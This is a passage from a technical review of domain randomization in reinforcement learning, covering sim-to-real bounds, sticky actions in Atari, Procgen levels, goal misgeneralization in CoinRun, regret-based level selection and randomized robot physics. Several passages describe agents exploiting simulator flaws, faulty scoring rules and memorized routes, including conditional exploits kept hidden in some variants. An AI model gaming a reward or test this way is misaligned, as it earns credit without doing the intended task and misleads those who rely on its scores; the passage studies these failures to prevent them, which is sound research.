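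The boundary between the two errors depends on what the designer chose to vary. In their review, Muratore and colleagues trace the reality gap to wrong parameter estimates, omitted physical phenomena, and numerical integration that advances time in discrete steps. Randomizing parameters directly addresses only the first. For example, simulators often underestimate friction, and the resulting motor commands may be too weak to get the real robot moving. Some training variants will penalize weak commands if the randomized range includes the true friction, but if the whole range is too low, every variant underestimates friction and the underestimate is part of the shared error.

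Measuring the shared error requires information from outside the generator. The review describes how Kadian and colleagues, who work on robot navigation, correlate policies' performance in simulation with their performance in the matching real environment. They treat a low correlation as a sign that the agent exploited the simulator. Unlike the optimality gap, this measure requires runs on a real robot. Policies A and C would rank in opposite orders in simulation and in reality.

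Real runs can also guide the randomization. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, warn that the optimistic bias gets worse when the training environment differs from the target, and worse still when the model leaves out physical phenomena. Their method trains a policy on one distribution of parameters, measures its return on the real machine, and uses the result to choose the next distribution. They transferred policies to real machines for both tasks they tested, swinging up a pendulum and catching a ball in a cup.

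In the constructed example, this method would discover that C is bad, which SPOTA could not. It still couldn't produce A, because it can change only how often each variant appears. C outscores A in every variant, so training will prefer C to A under any distribution of them. To get A, someone would have to repair the flaw or add variants without it.

### A guarantee for long episodes

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that a policy trained only in randomized simulators can come close to the best possible performance in the real environment.

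Chen and colleagues model each variant as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state. The simulator is a set of M MDPs that differ in their transition probabilities. At the start of each episode, the program picks one at random with equal probability and keeps it for all H steps. The agent isn't told which one it has. This setting is known as a latent MDP. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return, and they allow the policy to use everything that has happened so far in the episode.

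The quantity they bound is the sim-to-real gap, which is the return of the best policy for the real environment minus the return of the trained policy there. In their setting it can be at most H, the loss of a policy that misses all the reward at every step. They prove that it is at most of the order

D · √( M³ · H · log(MH) )

where D limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The important part is the square root of H. Ignoring the logarithm, an episode a hundred times as long has a bound only ten times as large, so the guaranteed loss per step falls to a tenth. If the variants are clearly distinguishable, with at least one action in one state whose outcome probabilities differ by some minimum amount for every pair of variants, the bound grows only with powers of log H.

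The proof compares the trained policy with a simpler one that someone could write by hand. Suppose the simpler policy loses at most c points, relative to the best possible, in each of the M variants. Its total loss over all variants is then at most Mc. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its total loss can't be larger. No individual loss is negative, so the trained policy's loss in any one variant, including the real one, is also at most Mc.

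The remaining step is to find a simpler policy with small c. When the variants are clearly distinguishable, Chen and colleagues use a policy that tries informative actions to rule out variants until one is left, then acts optimally for it. When some variants are too similar to tell apart, they use a learning algorithm whose loss grows with √H. They also prove that every policy has a worst-case loss of at least order √(DMH), so the growth with √H cannot be improved, though the dependence on M might be.

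Simulators with continuous parameters have infinitely many variants, and the chance of drawing one that exactly matches the real environment is zero. For this case, Chen and colleagues require that training sometimes draws a variant close to the real environment, and that the trained policy earns a similar return in close variants. The main term of the bound is divided by the probability of drawing a close variant. If one variant in a thousand is close enough, that term is a thousand times as large as it would be if all of them were.

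### When the real environment is not among the variants

All these bounds assume that one member of the simulator set represents the real environment, as Chen and colleagues state openly. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the same condition as the aim of domain randomization, which is to train on a distribution broad enough to include the real world. Fickinger and colleagues also keep the assumption. They fit the distribution of parameters to recorded data from the real system and prove that the fit converges to the true parameters as the data grow, but the proof requires that true parameters exist.

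The proof adds up losses over the M variants and relies on the real environment being one of them. If the engine has a flaw that exists in every variant but not in reality, the real environment is not among the variants, and the sum contains no term for it. A total loss of zero is then compatible with any loss in reality.

Dividing the scores in the constructed example by 20 turns them into rewards per step. A earns 0.5 everywhere, while C earns 0.7 in every simulated variant and 0.1 in reality. If B is left out, C is optimal in every simulated variant and so has no loss there. In reality it loses 0.4 per step compared with A, or 400 points in an episode of 1,000 steps. The loss grows in proportion to the episode length H, the fastest rate possible.

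The policy's memory doesn't help either. A policy that remembers the episode so far could detect that the exploit had stopped working and switch to the intended task. But the exploit always works in training, so the reward never depends on what the policy does after it fails. The best policy in simulation may therefore do anything in that case.

If the grader is flawed, the result can be useless even when the assumption holds. Chen and colleagues measure success in the real environment with the same reward function as in simulation. If that function is the CoastRunners score and the simulated water behaves exactly like real water, the theorem guarantees that a real boat will hit almost as many targets as possible. If we instead measure success by the intended task, the real environment has a reward function that no simulated variant has, so it is again outside the set.

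Small errors in a simulator often cause only small losses in average return, but they can still lead a policy to break a hard limit. *SPiDR* (2025), which deals with safe transfer to real robots, constructs a case where every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real environment. No matter how training weights the simulators, the policy with the highest return takes an action that exceeds the safety limit in reality. Only one policy is safe in this case, and plain domain randomization can't learn it.

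The obvious remedy is to include variants that lack the flaw. How many are needed depends on whether the agent can tell which variants have it. Suppose a fraction p of the variants lack C's flaw, and C scores only 2 in them. C's average is then 14 − 12p, which falls below A's 10 only when p exceeds one third. A policy that can recognize the flawless variants may play honestly in those and keep exploiting the rest. That would be good enough for the real environment, which is all the theorem guarantees, but the policy would still contain the exploit.

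The agent must also be able to identify its variant without losing too much reward. Chen and colleagues give an example in which an agent's first choice is irreversible and only one option is right in each variant. The agent can't identify its variant before choosing, so it usually gets stuck with no reward, and its loss grows in proportion to H.

In another of their examples, the variants include the real environment, but it is too rare to affect which policy is best on average. One action always pays 0.5 per step. The other pays 1 in the real environment and less than 0.25 in every other variant. For episodes of 100 steps, their construction uses 405 variants. Trying the second action once loses at least 0.25 points in 404 of them and gains at most 50 points in the real one, a gain of about 0.12 points when averaged over all 405. The policy with the best average score therefore never tries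 the second action, and it earns 50 of a possible 100 points in the real environment.

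## Memorized routes and generator regularities in randomized games

Some of the clearest experiments on exploits that depend on a particular variant come from video games, because researchers can train the same agent with and without variation. Agents that had memorized particular levels did badly once the levels or the timing of the controls changed. Variation was much less effective against habits that relied on features the generator put in every level.

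### Replaying a route in a game that never changes

Many early results in deep reinforcement learning came from the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform on which programs can play dozens of Atari 2600 games. The console had no source of random numbers and the platform was also deterministic, so each game started in the same state and the same sequence of joystick actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore score well by storing one good sequence and replaying it regardless of what was on the screen. Such a policy is called open-loop, whereas a closed-loop policy chooses each action based on what it observes.

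Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested how well memorization alone could do with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions and observations it has tried as a path in a tree, along with the rewards, but doesn't learn what an enemy or a missile looks like. It needs to visit a branch only once to record its reward, because the game will respond identically next time. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the paths to find the most valuable action at each point. It then plays the best path found so far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one.

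Machado and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. Their own tests compared it with two learning algorithms on five games. One was DQN, the neural-network method that first reached human level in a large share of Atari games, and the other was Sarsa(λ), an older algorithm, combined with hand-designed visual features.

They then added a small amount of randomness called sticky actions. At each time step the agent chooses an action a, and the platform executes

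A_t = a with probability 1 − ς, or the previous action with probability ς

With ς set to 0.25, a new action has a one-in-four chance of being late at each step. If a memorized route contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. A late jump leaves the game in a state the stored route was not made for, but an agent that watches the screen can correct for the delay.

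The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes of training, after 50 million frames of play.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky | Sarsa(λ), deterministic | Sarsa(λ), sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 4,173 | 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
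| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 1,340 | 1,204 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 723 | 583 |

Without randomness, the Brute had the highest score in Asterix and Space Invaders. When randomness was added, it came last in every game and lost 62 to 96 percent of its score in the four games where it had scored more than a point or two. DQN's scores changed by at most 11 percent and Sarsa(λ)'s by at most 19 percent. The Brute failed even though Machado and colleagues had extended it to estimate the probabilities of different outcomes, probably because random delays make the tree branch at nearly every step, so the program seldom returns to a path it has already tried.

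Sticky actions soon became common. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turned them on by default. Sticky actions typically lowered the scores of DQN and a newer algorithm, Rainbow, but Rainbow still scored higher than DQN.

Randomizing only the start of the game is much less effective. Some researchers began each test with a random number of idle steps, or from a random point in a human's game. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well under both schemes, because everything after the start remains deterministic. The Brute's tree can hold a separate route for each starting position, so the result is a conditional exploit. An agent can also use a bug that needs perfect timing, as in Q\*bert. Sticky actions disturb the whole episode, which leaves no fixed stretch to memorize.

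But sticky actions disturb only the timing of the agent's moves. Machado and colleagues mention that in some games an agent can maximize its score by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring the main goal. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a late action and continue the loop. Sticky actions also leave the layout of each game unchanged, so the agent keeps meeting nearly identical situations.

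### Sixteen games with generated levels

That last objection comes from Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, who consider sticky actions a superficial remedy. Their alternative was Procgen, the suite of 16 games with separate training and test levels mentioned in the opening section. The games imitate the style of Atari, but a generator builds each level from a seed, which sets the layout, the pictures and backgrounds, the positions of objects, and when enemies appear. In Maze, for example, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes that range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. In Leaper, a relative of *Frogger*, the number of road and river lanes varies.

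Each game's rules and scoring code are the same in every level. Transitions are deterministic, so repeating the same actions in the same level gives the same outcome. Even the enemies in Chaser, a game modelled on *Ms. Pac-Man*, make pseudorandom choices that depend on the level's seed. A memorized route therefore works perfectly in the level it came from but is useless in others, so an agent that has memorized many routes must recognize the level to choose the right one.

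Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels from the full distribution. Each agent trained for 200 million steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. In almost every game, agents overfitted to the small sets, scoring much better on training levels than on new ones. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close this generalization gap. Training on a hundred levels did not prevent memorization, though the scores don't show whether agents had memorized whole routes or only the right reaction to a familiar picture.

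In many of the games, training scores also rose with the number of levels once the set was large enough. This is consistent with the earlier proof that the expected best score cannot rise with n, because the proof concerns the best possible policy for each set of levels, which PPO often fails to find. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set contains an implicit curriculum, in which agents learn skills on easier levels that they need for harder ones. When they trained agents on a single difficult level in each of eight games, the average return was zero in all eight. Variation can thus also help against exploits by making the intended task learnable, an effect the averaging argument leaves out.

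In Procgen, larger networks did better on unseen levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on 500 levels per game, the largest with about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest of the same design. The result is a useful check on Jakobi's claim that ignoring a varying feature is easier than using it, because that claim came from experiments with very small networks, and larger ones might be expected to memorize more. But the Procgen networks received only the current image and kept no memory of earlier ones, so the result doesn't cover agents that act first to find out which variant they are in.

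Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels to isolate the effect of generating new ones. Every episode began on the same level, the agent moved to the next each time it succeeded, and the first failure ended the episode. This roughly imitates an Atari game, where the stages always come in the same order. An agent could in principle reach any number of levels, but it rarely got past the twentieth.

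In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, and the training curves suggested real progress. When Cobbe and colleagues then tested the agents on levels in random order, scores collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the levels. The game rules and scoring code were the same in training and test, so the difference in scores came from the levels.

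### What every generated level has in common

The table lists some of the constraints that Cobbe and colleagues built into their generators, usually to give the game a sensible shape or keep it solvable.

| Game | Varies between levels | Same in every level |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Platform sections, crates, obstacles | The player starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right |
| Ninja | Platforms, bombs | The mushroom that earns the reward is at the end of the level |
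| Climber | Platforms, monsters, most of the stars | The last platform has a star |
| Chaser | Maze layout, enemies' starting positions | The maze has no dead ends, and the three large stars are in different quarters |
| Miner | Positions of boulders, diamonds and exit | No object starts next to the player, and the number of boulders and diamonds is roughly constant |

One of their measurements gives an idea of how much such constraints can be worth. To put scores from different games on a common scale, they needed the score that was trivially achievable in each game, so they trained policies with the observations hidden. In CoinRun, on the hard setting, they put this floor at 5 points. Collecting the coin earns 10, so a blind policy reached it in about half the levels. In Jumper, where the player may have to climb or descend to find a carrot, the floor was only 1 point out of 10.

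A blind policy cannot recognize a level, so its score must come from what levels have in common or from levels so easy that almost any movement solves them.

### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, which is older than the rest of Procgen. In that original version, the player started at the far left of every level and the coin, the only source of reward, was at the far right. An agent could therefore earn full reward either by seeking the coin or by heading for the end of the level.

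In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated these two strategies. They trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In these levels the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it earned 10 points and ended the episode. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

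The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one training rewarded. A shortage of training levels is unlikely to explain this, because the agent trained on 100,000, ten times the largest number Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the generalization gap.

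The success rate can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a similar experiment in which the agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. A player who runs to the right will often touch a coin on the way, and the paper suggests the remaining difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving after passing it.

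Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often a policy would collect the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline, even when its training included no randomly placed coins. It may have been weakly attracted to the coin or may have had some other advantage over the baseline.

They also found that one regularity of the generator can hide another. PPO trains a policy, which chooses the actions, together with a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic predicted the most reward near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, a policy that followed the critic's predictions would have stopped at the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and continued to the right. In training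 the coin had always been both far to the right and next to a wall, and the policy had learned to go right while the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward.

Agents can also learn regularities other than position. In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, following the colour instead of the shape. In a third game, an agent earned reward only by opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When tested in levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them.

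### Why a mislearned goal is not an exploit

The CoinRun agent did the intended task in training by reaching the coin, and it was correctly rewarded for doing so. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent earned nothing for running past it. An agent that exploits a bug or a faulty grader instead earns a high reward without doing the task. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction between goal misgeneralization and a misspecified reward, noting that an agent with a mislearned goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

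Randomization corrects a mislearned goal better than it corrects an exploit of this kind. Once the coin is elsewhere in some training levels, the existing reward penalizes an agent that ignores it. When the scoring rule is faulty, as in CoastRunners, moving the targets leaves the agent with the same incentive to hit them.

The two problems also differ in how many variants must be altered to fix them. In the constructed example from the previous section, the shared exploit outscored the honest policy, so more than a third of the variants had to lack the flaw before the honest policy scored higher overall. A runner that ignores the coin scores the same as a coin-seeker when the coin is at the end and worse when it is somewhere else. If training always found the best policy, even one altered level in a million would be enough to produce a coin-seeker.

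### How often the pattern must be broken

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Agents trained with 2 percent of such levels missed the coin far less often than those trained with none, and larger shares reduced misses further.

A generator can also loosen the pattern in every level instead of breaking it in a few. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of each level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues tried something similar in Maze, placing the cheese randomly within a region at the upper right corner. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite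 large. The amount of variation needed therefore differs between games.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove why a small share of altered levels may fail. They compare the true goal, such as reaching the coin, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the end of the level. A level distinguishes the two if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall more than some margin L short of the best possible return. In all the other levels, pursuing the proxy perfectly also earns the best possible return. The proof uses these quantities, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

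- α is the share of distinguishing levels in training.
- β is the share of distinguishing levels where people use the agent.
- ε is how far below the best possible average return training may stop.

If α is no greater than ε, training may end with a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. That policy loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. In use, it loses more than βL. For example, if the coin is away from the end in 1 percent of levels and training gets within 2 percent of the best return, a policy that ignores the coin would count as well trained.

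The same reasoning gives a share of distinguishing levels that is sufficient to rule out the wrong policy. A policy that loses more than L in every distinguishing level loses more than αL on average, so training to within ε rules it out if αL is at least ε. Below that share, the outcome depends on which policies the network learns most easily. The theorem shows that training could produce the wrong policy, but doesn't predict how often it will.

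Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this in three small maze games where a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the agent's observation marks the dish more prominently than the cheese. The third is a version of the keys-and-chests game. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 100 percent. Agents trained by domain randomization saw new levels throughout training, so they had little opportunity to memorize individual mazes.

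Distinguishing levels had to make up about 10 percent of these agents' training levels in the corner and keys games, but only about 1 percent in the dish game. Below those shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones. Training for substantially longer helped only slightly in the dish game. Across these three games and CoinRun, the share that worked was between 1 and 10 percent, but all four games are simple and there were few tests.

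### Giving more weight to levels where the agent does badly

A designer who doesn't know about a regularity can't decide to break it in 10 percent of levels. A generator may still break it now and then by chance, and training could look for those levels and repeat them. The method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study does this by measuring regret, which they define for each level as

regret = best possible return in the level − the agent's return in the level

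Regret is high if the mouse runs to the corner while the cheese is elsewhere, but it is zero if walls enclose the cheese, because every policy then earns zero. This makes regret a better basis than low scores for choosing training levels. Choosing the lowest-scoring levels would favour impossible ones, and agents the researchers trained this way did not become competent in any levels.

Minimax regret training seeks the policy with the lowest regret when an adversary chooses the worst levels for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training comes within ε of this optimum, the policy's return is within ε of the best possible under any distribution of levels from the same space. Because the policy can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level, so the trained policy's worst-case regret is at most ε. Its regret under any distribution of levels can't be higher,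 because the adversary could have chosen the same distribution. The guarantee doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing levels in the original generator.

Prioritized level replay, one of two existing algorithms that approximate this adversary, keeps a collection of levels (4,096 in these experiments) and trains the agent only on those. It regularly draws new levels from the generator, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. A level with misplaced cheese therefore stays in the collection as long as the agent handles it badly, and is replaced once the agent has learned to find the cheese.

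The second algorithm, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used. In the main experiments, it made each copy with 12 random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. The edits never moved the cheese, so they couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many distinguishing levels from an existing one.

Estimating regret requires knowing the best possible return in a level. The researchers tried two methods. The practical one uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. The other, which they call an oracle, calculates the true maximum with a route-finding algorithm, which is possible in a small maze but not in most environments.

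In most settings, both algorithms gave distinguishing levels far more weight than the generator did. In the corner game, every version learned to find the cheese when only 1 percent of generated levels placed it away from the corner, while plain randomization needed 10 percent. ACCEL with the oracle was reliable in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to 1 in 100,000. By a rough count from the published settings, the generator produces about 1.6 million levels in one run of the corner game, so at that share only about 16 would have the cheese away from the corner. Training took longer because the algorithms must play extra episodes to estimate regret. For the two cheese games, it took about 80 minutes instead of 40 on the same hardware.

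### Where regret-based selection fails

ACCEL did worse than plain randomization in the keys game when it used the practical estimate of regret. Distinguishing levels there have 10 keys and only 3 chests, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance. If it has never played such a level well, its best past return is low, and the estimated regret is small even though the true regret is large. The algorithm then neglects the levels that the agent most needs to practise. Editing made this worse, and prioritized replay, which can't edit levels, was less affected. The researchers consider better regret estimates an important problem for future work.

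Neither algorithm can give more weight to a level that never appears. As distinguishing levels became rarer, every method except ACCEL with the oracle eventually failed in at least one game, and all the main versions failed when there were none. In further tests, the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests. ACCEL then learned the true goal even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels, but someone had to make the cheese's position editable.

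For the corner game, the researchers tested agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. More advanced methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels made agents reliable in more of these tests, but some agents still failed when the cheese was in particular positions. An average over random levels would make such failures hard to notice.

The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything about its level. Some regret may then be unavoidable, because no policy can suit two levels that look alike but require different actions. If the worst-case levels have a lot of unavoidable regret, minimax training doesn't reward reducing regret on other levels below that amount. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refined objective that could address this.

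Regret depends on the reward, which is its most serious limitation for dealing with exploits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. In the constructed example, the honest policy scores 10 in ordinary variants and the shared exploit scores 14, so the honest policy's regret is 4. In the rare variant with B's loophole, the best score is 30, so the honest policy's regret is 20. Regret-based selection would therefore give that variant the highest priority for practice, although it makes up only one variant in 50.

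In this example, a policy with zero regret would use the shared flaw in ordinary variants and B's loophole where it exists, so the policy would be a conditional exploit. An agent trained with plain randomization might never learn to use the loophole, because adding it to the shared flaw raises the average score by only 0.32 points. Regret-based selection would repeat the rare variant until the agent learned to use the loophole.

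## Randomized physics parameters and policies that infer them

Dynamics randomization is domain randomization applied to physical quantities, such as the mass of each part of a robot, the friction of each surface, and the delay between a command and the movement that follows. On some real robots it has turned near-total failure into frequent success, while on at least one it was unnecessary. A policy with memory can infer some of the current values within seconds and adjust its movements to them. Roboticists want policies to have this ability, but a policy would also need it to use a conditional exploit.

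### New physics for every episode

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a random point on a table. They randomized the simulator's dynamics partly because deep reinforcement learning tends to exploit a simulator's idiosyncrasies and produce behaviour that can't work in reality.

"Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization" varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each link of the arm, the damping of each joint, the puck's mass and friction, and the height of the table. Each parameter had its own range. For example, link masses ranged from a quarter of the default value to four times that value, and the puck's friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5. At the start of each episode, the program drew new values and kept most of them fixed until the episode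 ended about four seconds later. Training maximized the average return over these draws. The reward at each step was 0 when the puck was close enough to the target and −1 otherwise.

The time between actions and the sensor noise changed at every step instead. Each time between actions included a random extra delay, whose average was chosen at random between 1 and 8 milliseconds for each episode. This matches Jakobi's advice to change the amount of noise between trials. The relative size of the sensor noise was the same in every episode, so a policy could in principle have come to depend on that noise, as Jakobi's light-seeker did.

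Peng and colleagues did little to match the simulator to the real arm. When they sent both the same commands, the joints moved along visibly different paths.

### Training the same robots without randomization

A network trained with fixed physics succeeded in 51 percent of simulated episodes with randomly drawn parameters, but it never got the puck to its target in 10 attempts on the real arm. When trained with randomized physics, the same kind of network succeeded in 67 percent of 12 attempts on the arm, and a network with memory succeeded in 89 percent of 28.

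A year later, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a harder problem, in which a five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block in its palm to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets in a row. The researchers varied physical parameters and also added effects that their simulator lacked, such as slack in the motors, delayed actions and small random forces on the block.

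Both teams repeated the training with some of the variation removed and tested the resulting policies on the real robot. All the policies in this table had memory.

| Robot | Variation in training | Result on the real robot | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | All parameters | 89% success | 28 |
| Arm | All except link masses | 64% | 22 |
| Arm | All except puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| Arm | All except time between actions | 29% | 17 |
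| Arm | All except sensor noise | 25% | 12 |
| Hand | Everything | Median of 13 targets in a row | 10 |
| Hand | Everything except sensor noise | 8.5 | 10 |
| Hand | Everything except physics parameters | 2 | 10 |
| Hand | Everything except the added effects | 2 | 10 |
| Hand | None | 0 | 10 |

The samples are small, and even with full randomization the results for the hand range from 1 target to 50. Still, six of the ten fully randomized trials beat the best trial without randomization. Andrychowicz and colleagues also alternated between policies during testing so that wear on the hand would not favour any of them.

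Varying the physics parameters was not enough for the hand. Without the added effects, the median fell to 2, the same as when the physics parameters stayed fixed. No setting of friction or mass can reproduce slack in the motors, for example, if the simulator doesn't model it. The real hand also had screw holes that sometimes caught the edge of the block, and the simulated hand had none. The team had little success with a sphere, perhaps because they hadn't varied any parameters that govern rolling.

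They also withheld the real hand's touch sensor readings from the policy, because the readings depend on things like air pressure and temperature, which would have been hard to simulate. This is another defence against exploits, since a policy can't learn to rely on a false signal that it doesn't receive.

These comparisons show that policies trained on fixed physics depended on details of the simulator, but not whether they exploited its errors. A policy that has learned a legitimate push for one exact friction value will fail on the real table, and so will one that uses an error in the contact model. Neither study traces the failures to a particular defect.

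### A quadruped that didn't need randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) obtained the opposite result with Laikago, a four-legged robot. They trained policies for trotting and pacing without varying the physics. Both gaits worked on the real robot without further training, although earlier researchers had failed to transfer similar motions directly to a Laikago.

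In simulation, they tested three policies per gait by adding weight, weakening the motor controller, delaying commands, pushing the robot sideways and putting it on slopes. A policy passed if the robot stayed upright for more than ten seconds. The policies tolerated errors beyond the ranges other researchers typically randomize over. The trotting robot could carry about 9 kg of extra mass in simulation and 10 kg in reality. Pacing transferred less well, as the robot could carry 20 kg in simulation but only 8 kg in reality.

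Xie and colleagues then changed two design choices to resemble the earlier work, to find out why others had failed. In one version, the pacing policy no longer received an estimate of the body's velocity. In the other, the trotting robot's motor controller was four times as stiff. Both versions failed on the real robot, with and without dynamics randomization. The pacing robot couldn't control its sideways drift and often fell over, and training it with random sideways pushes didn't help. The stiff trotting robot was sensitive to the exact moment its feet touched the ground.

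The paper concludes that dynamics randomization is neither necessary nor sufficient in some settings. This is compatible with the results for the arm and the hand if randomization helps only where success depends on something the simulator models inaccurately. Laikago's reward may be part of the explanation. The policy was rewarded for following a rough sketch of the desired gait, which left little room for unusual movements. The arm's reward depended only on where the puck ended up, and its policy learned several ways of moving it, including pressing on one side to tip the puck up before sliding it. A policy with that much freedom is more likely to find a movement that works only in the simulator.

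Xie and colleagues don't claim that their result extends to every robot. They mention that another quadruped, the Ghost Minitaur, needed randomized delays, and they expect simulator errors to matter more for running and jumping.

### What wide ranges cost

Randomization made Laikago move more cautiously, reducing the trotting policy's speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second in both simulation and reality. Among the pacing policies without velocity information, it raised the longest tolerable delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds but halved the extra weight the robot could carry, from 18 to 9 kg. The real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so it didn't need the extra delay tolerance. Xie and colleagues recommend varying only the parameters that cause trouble. Randomizing delay alone worked as intended, raising the tolerable delay from 17 to 32 milliseconds on both the simulated and the real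 robot.

Laikago's policies had no memory, which probably contributed to their caution. If a slippery floor and a rough one produce the same sensor readings but require different steps, a policy that receives only the current readings has to use the same step on both, and the step that performs best on average is a compromise.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) suggests that narrow ranges can also hurt performance. It compares three sets of ranges by how far a humanoid robot's forward speed strayed from the commanded speed. The error was 0.20 metres per second for the intermediate ranges, 0.27 for the wide ones and 0.35 for the narrow ones. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The paper attributes the worse performance with excessively wide ranges to conservative behaviour.

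Wide ranges also slow learning. OpenAI reported a threefold slowdown for the pushing arm. The hand needed about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of computing) to learn its task with fixed physics, and about 100 years (50 hours of computing) to do equally well with full randomization.

In more extreme cases the policy may hardly learn, though this depends on the algorithm. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that PPO struggled when the robot was pushed every one to three seconds, whereas FastSAC and FastTD3 learned quickly under the same conditions.

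Designers often avoid the problem by adding variation gradually. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the minimum delay between command and action rises from 2 to 5 time steps during training. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoids to imitate recorded human motion, starts on flat ground and introduces uneven terrain only after the midpoint of its first training phase, because early variation would spoil the style of the movements. The researchers also adjusted the randomization to particular robots. When a Unitree G1 walked with stiff ankles, they added rougher terrain to correct this, and they randomized joint friction for another humanoid, Atlas R1, because its ankles tended to stick.

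### Memory and the current physics

A policy with memory doesn't have to compromise in the same way. If the puck slides further than expected after the first push, the floor or the puck must be slippery, and the policy can push more gently from then on.

Peng and colleagues gave their policy this ability with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next. The LSTM received the robot's current state and previous action, but not the target position, which contains no information about the physics. During training, a second network that predicted future reward received the true parameters, but the policy never did, so it had to infer whatever it needed to know about them.

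The LSTM policy succeeded on the real arm 89 percent of the time. A network without internal memory that received the last eight states and actions succeeded 70 percent of the time, hardly better than the 67 percent of the network that received only the current state. When the researchers taped a packet of crisps under the puck, which reduced friction and changed how the puck touched the table, the LSTM policy still succeeded in 91 percent of attempts.

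The robot hand reached a median of 13 targets in a row with an LSTM policy and 3.5 or lower with memoryless ones, although the tests took place on different days. The memoryless policies often got stuck and ran out of time. In a simulator with fixed physics, memoryless and LSTM policies learned equally fast and did equally well, so the memory was useful mainly because the physics varied.

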